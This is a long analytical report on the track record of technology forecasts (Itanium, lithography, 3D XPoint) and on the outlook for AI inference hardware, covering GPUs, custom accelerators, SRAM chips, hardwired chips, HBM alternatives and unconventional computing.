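In 2003, AMD offered customers an easier route with Opteron, which extended x86 to 64 bits and ran existing programs at full speed. AMD said the extension needed only 2% to 3% more silicon. Intel had been working quietly on a similar chip, and in 2004 it added AMD's 64-bit instructions to its Xeon server processors.

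The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004) cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that computer makers shipped 60,000 Opteron servers in the second quarter of 2004, up from 2,735 a year earlier, and 5,665 Itanium servers. Itanium still led in revenue, with $319 million against $191 million, because the average Itanium server cost about $56,000 and the average Opteron server about $3,200.

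### IDC's Itanium forecasts

The research firm IDC repeatedly forecast sales of Itanium servers. The 2009 outcome in the table is an estimate based on HP's sales, since HP was selling about 95% of Itanium systems by then.

| When IDC made the forecast | Year forecast | Forecast sales | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch (earliest forecast) | 2002 | About $37 billion | Under $0.5 billion |
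| 2000 | 2004 | $28 billion | $1.4 billion |
| About 2005 | 2009 | $6.6 billion | About $3.7 billion |

The forecast for Itanium sales in 2004 was 20 times too high. Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn* reports IDC's count of 33,623 Itanium servers sold that year. Gartner counted 26,005, though its revenue figure was nearly the same.

IDC lowered its forecasts many times, but early on it mostly predicted the same steep growth, starting later. According to EEJournal, the second forecast started a year after the first and rose even faster, to $30 billion within two years. The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* reports that in early 2004 IDC cut its forecast for 2007 from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion. IDC's forecast for 2009, reported by the Dutch trade magazine Computable, assumed growth of 35% a year. IDC based it on a survey of 500 server administrators,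 in which two-thirds of those using HP's older processors wanted to move to Itanium. Those customers had little choice, because HP was dropping the older chips, so their answers were weak evidence of what other customers wanted.

IDC's short-range forecasts were much more accurate. The Register (2003) reports that IDC predicted in December 2002 that 2003 would not be a good year for Itanium. Sales in 2003 were $479 million. Other researchers had also turned cautious by then. Markoff and Lohr report projections that Itanium would have less than 10% of the server market even in 2007. Its share of units that year was about 0.6%, by Gartner's figures.

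HP later paid Intel hundreds of millions of dollars to keep making Itanium, and Intel took its last orders in January 2020. The forecasters were right that most buyers would move from the computer makers' own 64-bit processors to mass-produced ones, but by 2009 most new servers had 64-bit x86 chips instead of Itanium. A forecast of total server capacity could still have been accurate even if it assumed the wrong chip.

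### The limits of optical lithography

Itanium's backers overestimated a new technology. In lithography, experts underestimated an old one for decades, even though they based their forecasts on physics.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. She starts from the standard formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

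smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the lens, the manufacturing process and the light-sensitive resist.

In 1977 experts took k to be 1 and thought 240 nanometres was about the shortest wavelength they could use. They put the largest practical numerical aperture at 0.167, because a wider cone stays in focus over a shorter distance:

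depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the size of the smallest feature. With k at 1, this limits the numerical aperture to 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167, at any wavelength. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, the smallest feature was therefore 240 ÷ 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres. Experts expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over before 1990.

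The formula was correct, but the numbers in it changed. The machines of 1977 focused light with mirrors, which made a larger aperture difficult. Machines with lenses arrived in 1978, and Nikon and Canon soon made much better lenses than anyone had expected. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size instead of three times as large, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

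The table applies the formula to these changes and to two later ones, using typical values for modern machines.

| | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | k | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' limit in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Better lenses, tighter focus control | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| Better resists and process control | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Immersion, from about 2007 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 |
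| Extreme ultraviolet, from about 2019 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 14 |

The smallest feature shrank 36-fold from the 1977 limit to immersion lithography. Larger apertures account for a factor of 8.1 and the lower k for 3.6. Shorter wavelengths, which the experts had concentrated on, account for a factor of only 1.2.

Henderson's own paper contains another failed forecast, made by experts in 1994, who put the limit of optical lithography at about 200 nanometres. This implied that the technology would lose its leading position within three or four years. A later industry roadmap, described by Resor, put the end after the 130-nanometre generation, and it too was soon out of date.

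Immersion, which puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, allowed apertures above 1. Chipmakers also began printing a single layer in several passes, which places lines closer together than the formula allows for one exposure. These methods made the need for a shorter wavelength less urgent. Around 2000, backers of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography hoped to have it in production by about 2005, but it entered volume use around 2019. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

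EUV light is close to X-rays, and engineers originally called the method soft X-ray lithography. So the replacement predicted in 1977 arguably did arrive, about 30 years late. Chipmakers still use EUV only for the finest layers and ordinary ultraviolet light for the rest.

Expecting that limit, IBM alone spent over $1 billion on X-ray lithography. The technology's developers first aimed at features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 they needed about 100 to compete. Pease concludes from the failure of X-ray and electron-beam machines that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. That seems too strict as a general rule, since memory chips overtook magnetic cores once the two cost about the same.

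The forecast that GPUs would stop getting faster around 2030 resembles the 1977 prediction, because designers again found other ways to increase speed. But some physical limits do hold, such as the limit on chip voltages. A predicted limit deserves more trust if it depends on few assumptions about other parts and what users will accept.

### 3D XPoint

In July 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a type of memory that kept its data without power. They said it was up to 1,000 times as fast as flash storage and 10 times as dense as DRAM. They hoped it would create a new layer of memory between DRAM and flash.

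Intel's first data-centre drive, in 2017, responded roughly ten times as fast as a good flash drive. Delays in the drive's electronics and its connection to the processor erased much of the 1,000-fold advantage. Modules that plugged in beside DRAM avoided those delays, but Intel didn't launch them widely until 2019. They worked only with certain Intel processors, and programmers had to change their software to use them fully.

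Price was a harder problem, because buyers wouldn't accept a memory slower than DRAM unless it was cheaper, and Intel and Micron had to produce a lot of 3D XPoint to make it cheaply. DRAM prices fell sharply in 2019. That year the analysts Tom Coughlin and Jim Handy forecast that 3D XPoint sales would exceed $16 billion by 2028.

Micron gave up on 3D XPoint memory in 2021, when its underused factory was costing about $400 million a year. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. The memory worked, and some customers liked it, but sales never covered the cost of improving it. A new memory for accelerators would have the same difficulty unless one very large buyer committed to it early.

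### Challengers to the GPU, 2016 to 2022

In August 2016 Intel bought Nervana, a start-up that designed chips for neural networks, reportedly for about $400 million. That November, Intel said it aimed to cut training times 100-fold compared with GPUs within about three years. It gave early chips to a few partners but didn't unveil a version for wider sale until November 2019. A month later Intel bought a rival start-up, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion, and soon ended work on Nervana's training chip.

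Nvidia's V100 of 2017, its first GPU with matrix units, did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about six times as many as the P100 of 2016. The A100 of 2020 did 312 trillion. A chip designed to be five times as fast as the P100 would have been slower than Nvidia's newer GPUs by the time it went on sale.

Graphcore, a British start-up founded in 2016, also lost out because AI models changed. Its processor kept data in on-chip memory and had no HBM, which suited the image networks of the time. One widely used network had about 25 million parameters, or 50 million bytes at 16 bits each. Graphcore's 2020 chip had about 900 million bytes of memory on the die. But GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters. Storing those parameters alone on-chip would have taken nearly 400 of Graphcore's processors. Graphcore added ordinary DRAM to its machines, but that was far slower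 than HBM.

Investors valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in December 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $205 million before tax. Nvidia's data-centre revenue over nearly the same period was about $15 billion. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024 for reportedly about $600 million, less than investors had put in. Another challenger, Wave Computing, went bankrupt in 2020.

Groq, like Graphcore, was founded in 2016 and relied on on-chip memory, but it didn't fail. It reached its deal with Nvidia, though only after inference had become a large business. Graphcore's failure therefore doesn't prove that relying on on-chip memory was a bad idea.

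The general forecast that specialised chips would spread held up better than most of the companies making them. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey expected custom chips to make up about half of data-centre training hardware by 2025, up from almost none. JPMorgan puts custom chips at 32% of all AI accelerators in 2025. The two figures measure different things, but the shift seems to have come somewhat later than McKinsey expected, and mainly through Google and Amazon, which could use their own chips immediately. As with Itanium, forecasters were better at predicting the direction of change than at predicting who would win.

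### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked larger collections of forecasts, which are a fairer sample than a few memorable failures.

Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), studied 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The figure was about 80% for computers and communication and below about 50% for every other field. Muehlhauser, in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), argues that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90% to 95% of their forecasts to come true.

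The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because one of the best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", would have been right whichever kind of computer businesses bought. Predicting that one particular design will replace another is much harder.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Experts did hardly better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so it would be risky to conclude from Itanium that the existing technology usually wins.

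The most systematic work on forecast accuracy began with a project for the US Defense Department that checked about 300 forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine factors and found that only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they were short-range or used quantitative methods. Quantitative methods were also best at predicting when something would happen, though experts were best at predicting whether it would. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a larger follow-up checked 1,055 forecasts and found that six of eight methods beat random guessing.

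The evidence on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate is mixed. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts of technology, the economy and other subjects, all made at least ten years ahead. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found "respectably high" accuracy in forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020.

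Part of the explanation may be how Mullins defined success. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A five-year forecast could be wrong by 18 months and still count as correct, and a 25-year forecast could be wrong by seven and a half years. This is a fair way to compare forecasting skill, but an error of seven years matters to a chipmaker deciding when to build a factory.

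Mullins found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, as did Fye and colleagues. This finding covers only events that happened, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the cases above, nearly all of which came late or never happened. Itanium never replaced x86, for example, so it would count as a failed forecast but would not affect the average delay.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that little can be learned from such collections of old forecasts. Most of the forecasts are vague, few come with a stated probability, and nobody knows how hard they were to make. He also doubts the studies' use of random guesses for comparison.

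### A base rate for replacements

No study has sampled forecasts of one hardware technology replacing another, so there is no proper base rate. If roughly half of the technologies that forecasters call likely appear within a generous deadline, the success rate should be lower for forecasts that a named technology will displace an incumbent by a stated year. One in four is a reasonable starting guess, though the evidence would also fit one in ten or two in five.

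A forecaster's estimate should be well above that figure when the new product is already selling, runs existing software and has large orders for the next year or two. Custom accelerators meet most of those conditions. The estimate should be well below that figure for a technology that still needs new software, a new kind of memory and new factories, especially if its launch date keeps slipping, as Itanium's did.

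Accelerators in 2035 may look different from those of 2026 even if each challenger is unlikely to succeed. Suppose five technologies each have a 10% chance of displacing HBM-based accelerators by 2035. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. They aren't fully independent, because all five would face the same software problem and compete against the same improving GPUs, so the true figure would probably be between 10% and 41%.

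## What is changing in accelerators now

Most of the GPU's current competitors address the same weakness, that chips read from memory much more slowly than they calculate. A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, rereading the parameters for each. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes from memory per operation in decode as in prefill.

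### The memory limit in numbers

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each. The parameters take up 70 billion bytes, and the H100's HBM delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. With one user, the fastest possible speed is

tokens per second = 3.35 trillion ÷ 70 billion = 48

At two operations per parameter, that is 6.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the chip's peak of 1,979 trillion.

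Serving more users at once adds arithmetic but no extra reading of parameters, so the two take equal time when

users = peak operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second) = 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35) = 295

With fewer than 295 users, memory limits the chip's output, and with more, arithmetic does.

This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache and reads them back to produce each new token. Each conversation needs its own cache. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 164,000 bytes per token in 8 bits, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 billion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of HBM and the parameters fill 70 billion, which leaves room for six such users, not 295. Six users would occupy about 2% of the arithmetic units.

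More memory would help only up to a point, because the chip must read 1.6 billion bytes of cache for every token. This limits it to about 2,000 tokens a second, however many users it serves. At that rate, it uses about 17% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Amazon's new open-weights model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Different users need different experts, so the chips must read nearly all 1.1 trillion parameters to serve a large group of users. The balance point on H100s would therefore rise 20-fold, to about 5,900 users.

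Other omissions have the opposite effect. Operators can store parameters in 4 bits, which halves the data to be read. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass. Text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, would mostly need more arithmetic and would largely remove the problem if it became popular.

HBM has improved more slowly than arithmetic and has also become more expensive. Its price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, before the shortage of 2026, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Ma and Patterson work at Google, which designs TPUs, but they criticize TPUs as much as GPUs. They point out that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

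### Custom accelerators

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium also use HBM, so they face the same memory limit. Their main advantage is price, but the buyer gives up some flexibility and a lot of existing software, and has to pay for a design team.

Google and Amazon now offer their chips to outsiders as well as using them themselves. Epoch AI treats Anthropic as a direct buyer of Google's TPUs from 2026. Amazon has only rented out its Trainium chips so far, but it plans to sell Trainium3 chips to other companies in 2027. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark run by their own firm, SemiAnalysis. However, the GB300 is no longer Nvidia's newest product, since Vera Rubin systems have begun shipping.

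Amazon's chip business has passed $25 billion in annual revenue, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). That figure appears to include Amazon's general-purpose processors and networking chips, yet it is only about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, annualised from the latest quarter.

Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have 10 times the computing performance of Trainium3 but only 5 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). If the tenfold figure compares the two chips in the same number format, Trainium4 will need twice as many simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. If it is for 4-bit numbers on Trainium4 and 8-bit numbers on Trainium3, the number of users needed may hardly change, because 4-bit parameters also halve the data read from memory.

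A year earlier, Amazon's targets for Trainium4 were 6 times the performance and 4 times the bandwidth. Amazon attributes part of the improvement to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use. The agents cut months of circuit optimisation to less than a week and made one important circuit 30% more efficient. If such tools shorten the whole design process, Nvidia's rivals will fall less far behind GPUs while they develop a chip. But Nvidia can use the same tools, so it is unclear who gains more.

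Amazon still buys GPUs in enormous numbers. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud division, said in a speech that Amazon already has "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Cloud customers ask for GPUs by name, so Amazon can't simply replace them with cheaper chips.

### Chips that keep data in on-chip memory

A second group of chips reads parameters from SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor die. SRAM typically uses six transistors per bit, so it takes up much more silicon than DRAM. The table compares Nvidia's Rubin GPU with its Groq 3 chip, using specifications from 3DTested, and adds two calculations.

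| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | 0.5 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB per second | 150 TB per second |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 13 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| Chips needed to hold Ergo in 8 bits | 4 | 2,200 |

Nvidia sells the Groq chips in racks of 256, called Groq 3 LPX. A rack does about 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*. The rack's arithmetic and memory are balanced at about four users, compared with 295 for the H100, so it can answer a few people very quickly without wasting most of its silicon. However, holding Ergo would take nine racks.

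Nvidia licensed the design from Groq in December 2025. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) notes that the licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could in principle license the technology to others. But Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 only three months later, though Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reasonably assumes that Groq had done most of the work before the deal.

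Groq 3 LPX reached full production in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. In a test by Artificial Analysis, it produced 3,400 tokens a second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000-token contexts. NVIDIA says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative.

At that speed, each token takes about 294 microseconds. Reading 31 billion bytes of parameters from one rack's SRAM would take less than one microsecond, so nearly all the time must go to other work, such as sending results between chips, doing the arithmetic and reading the long context. SRAM has removed the first bottleneck, so even faster memory would hardly help. This supports Ma and Patterson's argument that delays between chips now matter more than link bandwidth.

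They were less optimistic about SRAM itself. In January 2026 they called designs that use only SRAM "insufficient", because Groq and Cerebras, another maker of SRAM chips, had both needed to add external DRAM as models grew. Nvidia's system avoids this problem by combining Rubin GPUs with Groq chips. The GPUs process the prompt, and then both kinds of chip share the work on every layer of the model during decode. The Groq chips are therefore mainly an addition to the GPUs, and buyers still need HBM.

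Cerebras makes a single chip from almost a whole wafer. Its current chip has 44 GB of SRAM, nearly 90 times as much as a Groq 3, but Ergo would still fill 25 of these chips. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, reportedly for more than $10 billion. The order is large for Cerebras, but it equals only about 6% of the 12 gigawatts in OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware.

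Amazon joined this group on 1 December 2026 with Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM chip, according to Dolejš in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Amazon designed the system together with Ergo, which runs on it at up to 2,200 tokens a second. Reaching that speed for one user, with 8-bit parameters and no speculative decoding, would require reading 121 trillion bytes a second, which is more than the combined HBM bandwidth of five Rubin GPUs.

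This speed requires many more chips per model. NVIDIA projects that adding LPX racks to Vera Rubin could raise revenue per watt tenfold, assuming customers will pay much more for fast tokens than for slow ones. If most customers prefer the cheapest tokens, HBM chips that serve hundreds of users at once will remain the better purchase.

### Chips with the model built in

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas says this is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power.

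Those figures mean that an HC1 produces 730 times as many tokens as an H200 for the same energy, but only if the H200 produces about 233 tokens a second, which is roughly what it would achieve with a single user. An H200 serving many users at 20% of its peak would produce about 25,000 tokens a second in total. If 17,000 tokens a second is also the most that an HC1 can produce, its energy advantage over a busy H200 is still about 7-fold. Taalas also stored many of the parameters in only 3 bits, which it admits made the answers somewhat worse.

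The main drawback is that each chip can run only the model it was built for. Taalas limits this drawback by changing just two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, and says it can prepare a new design in about two months, before manufacturing. Meta released Llama 3.1, the model built into HC1, in July 2024, but the chip didn't appear until February 2026, when much better small models were available. Later chips should follow their models more quickly, since Taalas had to develop the whole method for the first one.

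Large models are also difficult to hardwire. Taalas's second chip is for models of about 20 billion parameters. At that density, Ergo would need 55 chips, each with a different design for its two changeable layers, and all of them would be useless once Amazon replaced the model. Hardwired chips therefore suit small models that a company will run unchanged in large volumes for a year or more, such as a speech recogniser or a content filter.

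AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026. The price was about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on later conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its GPUs, but the figure of 17,000 tokens a second still comes from what SiliconANGLE calls a test chip.

### New kinds of memory

Ma and Patterson propose changing the memory rather than abandoning it, using high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. They roughly estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack with the same bandwidth, so Ergo would fit in three stacks instead of 23.

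Flash has serious drawbacks, though. It uses up to twice as much power for the same bandwidth, takes microseconds to respond, and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. It could hold parameters, which don't change during inference, but accelerators would still need some HBM for the key-value cache, which changes with every token. The American flash maker SanDisk proposed the idea, and SK Hynix, a large HBM supplier, later joined the effort. In 2025, SanDisk planned to have samples in the second half of 2026, so large sales before 2028 seem unlikely.

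Another proposal moves some of the arithmetic closer to the memory. Ma and Patterson prefer putting processors on a separate die near the memory, because putting them on the memory die makes programmers split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. One version of the separate-die design places the arithmetic in the base die of an HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power by a factor of two to three.

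These proposals would affect memory makers very differently. Flash would reduce the amount of HBM per accelerator, while arithmetic in the base die would make HBM more valuable. Future HBM sales therefore depend on which proposals are adopted.

### Nvidia's share so far

Nvidia's share of the cumulative computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks, measured in H100-equivalents, fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025. These figures exaggerate the fall, because the records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other suppliers. Google had been using TPUs since 2015, so Nvidia's true share in 2022 was below 100%, though nobody has published a good estimate of it.

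Sales at the end of the period suggest that the decline in Nvidia's share had slowed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's share was about 22%, AMD and Amazon had about 5% each, and Huawei had 3%. A supplier's cumulative share stops falling when its share of new sales equals its share of all past sales. But one quarter of rough estimates can't establish a trend, and forecasters expect custom chips to gain share in 2026 and 2027.

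The figures also leave out Cerebras, Groq and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so a Groq 3 LPX rack counts as only about 160 H100s, although it has the memory bandwidth of more than 11,000.

Nvidia's sales have kept growing despite a falling share. The company reported that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 than any other company, mostly in TPUs. The GPU market can therefore grow even when one large owner relies mainly on its own design.

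### Will GPUs keep inference?

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2026 that no single chip is right for every job, but she expected GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can support new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). AMD sells GPUs, so she has an interest in this view. AMD also agreed to buy Taalas the following month and arranged to put Cerebras chips in its systems, which suggests that she takes alternatives to GPUs seriously.

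Flexibility is the best argument for GPUs. A Groq 3 chip has only about 60% of the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. If text diffusion replaced token-by-token generation, the Groq chip's bandwidth would lose much of its value, while a GPU's spare arithmetic capacity would become useful. A company that buys hardware for several years may well pay extra to avoid that risk.

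The risk is smaller for a company that designs both the model and the chip. Amazon, for example, can design Ergo's successor to suit Trainium. Xie and colleagues describe Ergo's design as very conservative, with no major innovations since early 2025, which makes it easy to design a chip for. But they list several newer ideas that are not used in Ergo, so model design in general has not settled.

Software helps GPUs too. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91% of the AI chip citations it counts in open research this year. This is good evidence about what researchers use when they try new ideas, which matters because of the hardware lottery. It is much weaker evidence about inference at large companies, which publish little about their hardware and have the resources to rewrite their programs.

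GPU makers have also bought or hired many of the people who might have displaced them. Besides moving to acquire Taalas, AMD hired the team behind Untether AI, another Toronto designer of inference chips, in 2025 (Nichols, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*). Nvidia now lets other companies' custom chips use its links and racks, so it can earn money from a data centre that contains fewer of its GPUs. These moves are a good reason to expect Nvidia and AMD to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the GPU to survive, because a company can keep its business while replacing its chips, as IBM did with mainframes.

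The first argument against using GPUs for inference is the memory limit, which Nvidia has in effect conceded by selling a separate chip for decode. ServeTheHome (2026) calls GPUs great at prefill but "so-so at decode". This weakness matters more with AI agents, which often have to finish one step before starting the next. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in sequence takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second but only 45 seconds at 2,200. Software developers waiting for the result will pay for the higher speed.

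Plenty of AI work isn't urgent. A company that summarises a million documents overnight cares about the cost per document, and chips with HBM can keep that cost down by serving many requests together. SRAM chips therefore seem likely to win much of the market for fast answers, but not most of inference. In the slower and cheaper part of the market, GPUs are threatened less by SRAM chips than by custom accelerators, which have similar memory to GPUs at lower prices.

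GPUs will probably keep most training outside Google and a large share of prefill until at least 2030. They could easily lose their majority of inference by then, mainly to TPUs and Trainium. GPUs would do better than this forecast if Nvidia cut its prices sharply. Hardwired chips would do much better than now seems likely if AI companies began keeping the same model in service for years.

### Analogue, optical, neuromorphic and reversible computing

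All the chips above do digital arithmetic with silicon transistors. Researchers have worked on four alternatives for decades. These have produced interesting results but are still far from replacing data-centre accelerators.

**Analogue computing** represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltage. If a memory cell stores a parameter as its electrical conductance, the current through it equals the voltage multiplied by the parameter. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the memory does multiply-accumulate operations without moving the parameters. But the results are noisy, and converting them to digital form uses energy.

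IBM researchers showed in 2025 that language models can be trained to tolerate the noise in analogue chips. After extra training, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, did about as well under simulated analogue noise as a digital version with 4-bit parameters. That year EnCharge AI, an American start-up, announced an analogue laptop chip rated at over 200 trillion operations a second at 8.25 watts. That is about five times the efficiency of Nvidia's B200, by the company's own specifications.

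EnCharge's larger card keeps models in ordinary DRAM with a bandwidth of about 270 billion bytes a second, so it would run the 70-billion-parameter model at fewer than 4 tokens a second for one user. Analogue arithmetic removes the memory limit only if the analogue cells hold the whole model, and no current chip has nearly enough of them.

**Optical computing** uses light to multiply. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and used about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. That is less efficient than the H100, a GPU from 2022, which does about 1.4 trillion per watt at the same precision.

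Microsoft researchers described a different optical machine that September and estimated that the approach could eventually be over 100 times as efficient as leading GPUs. Their machine handled 256 parameters at a time. A 70-billion-parameter model has about 270 million times as many, so the estimate depends on a large increase in scale. Light is much closer to wide use in the links between chips, where it competes with copper wires instead of transistors. Lightmatter now focuses on these links.

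**Neuromorphic computing** imitates some features of the brain, such as circuits that act only when a signal arrives. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip. They reported up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small Nvidia GPU, with half the energy. The two models had different designs, so some of the advantage may come from the model rather than the chip. The adapted model was also about 190 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model, and the GPU was made for robots and other small devices, not data centres.

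**Reversible computing** aims to recover energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. An ordinary circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and then discards the charge. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its steps backwards and return the charge to the power supply. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested its first chip, which recovered at most about half the energy in simple circuits. The company hopes eventually for a 4,000-fold improvement, which would matter most if ordinary transistors neared their efficiency limit. They are probably still far from it.

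The last column of the table gives rough guesses at the earliest date that sales could reach 100,000 data-centre accelerators a year. The guesses allow time for a product, its software and a factory, assuming development goes well.

| Approach | Most advanced result described here | Largest remaining gap | Earliest volume sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | Specialised chips for laptops | Storing large models in analogue cells | About 2030 |
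| Optical | Processor that runs standard networks | Efficiency below that of a GPU | Early 2030s |
| Neuromorphic | Model with 370 million parameters | Models and software that suit the chips | Mid-2030s |
| Reversible | Energy recovery in simple circuits | A complete, competitive processor | Late 2030s |

Most of these dates are probably too early, given how EUV lithography and 3D XPoint fared. Analogue chips have the best chance because some can be made in ordinary silicon factories. They may also do well in laptops and sensors even if they never reach data centres.

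### Which levels of hardware are likely to change

Accelerators are changing fastest at the level of the whole system. Nvidia and Amazon both introduced systems in 2026 that combine two kinds of accelerator, and AMD plans to do the same. By 2028, large inference sites will probably routinely contain at least two kinds, so forecasters will not be able to describe a data centre accurately by one chip model.

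Processor design is changing more slowly. GPUs and custom accelerators with matrix units should together supply over 90% of new capacity in 2030, measured in H100-equivalents. Their individual shares are much less certain because they depend on Nvidia's prices and the plans of a few large buyers.

HBM looks likely to remain the main type of memory in accelerators until about 2030. SRAM-based chips are gaining customers, but the largest suppliers pair them with chips that use HBM, and flash could replace only part of the HBM. There is perhaps a 5% chance that accelerators without HBM will supply most new capacity in 2030. The chance might be 20% to 25% for 2035, because that leaves time for flash or stacked memory to mature and for models to change.

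Silicon transistors are the part of today's accelerator designs least likely to be replaced. None of the four alternatives has beaten a current data-centre accelerator on a large language model, and two of them still use mostly silicon transistors. The chance that another device technology will do most AI arithmetic by 2035 is probably no more than 2%.

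## How long installed chips stay useful

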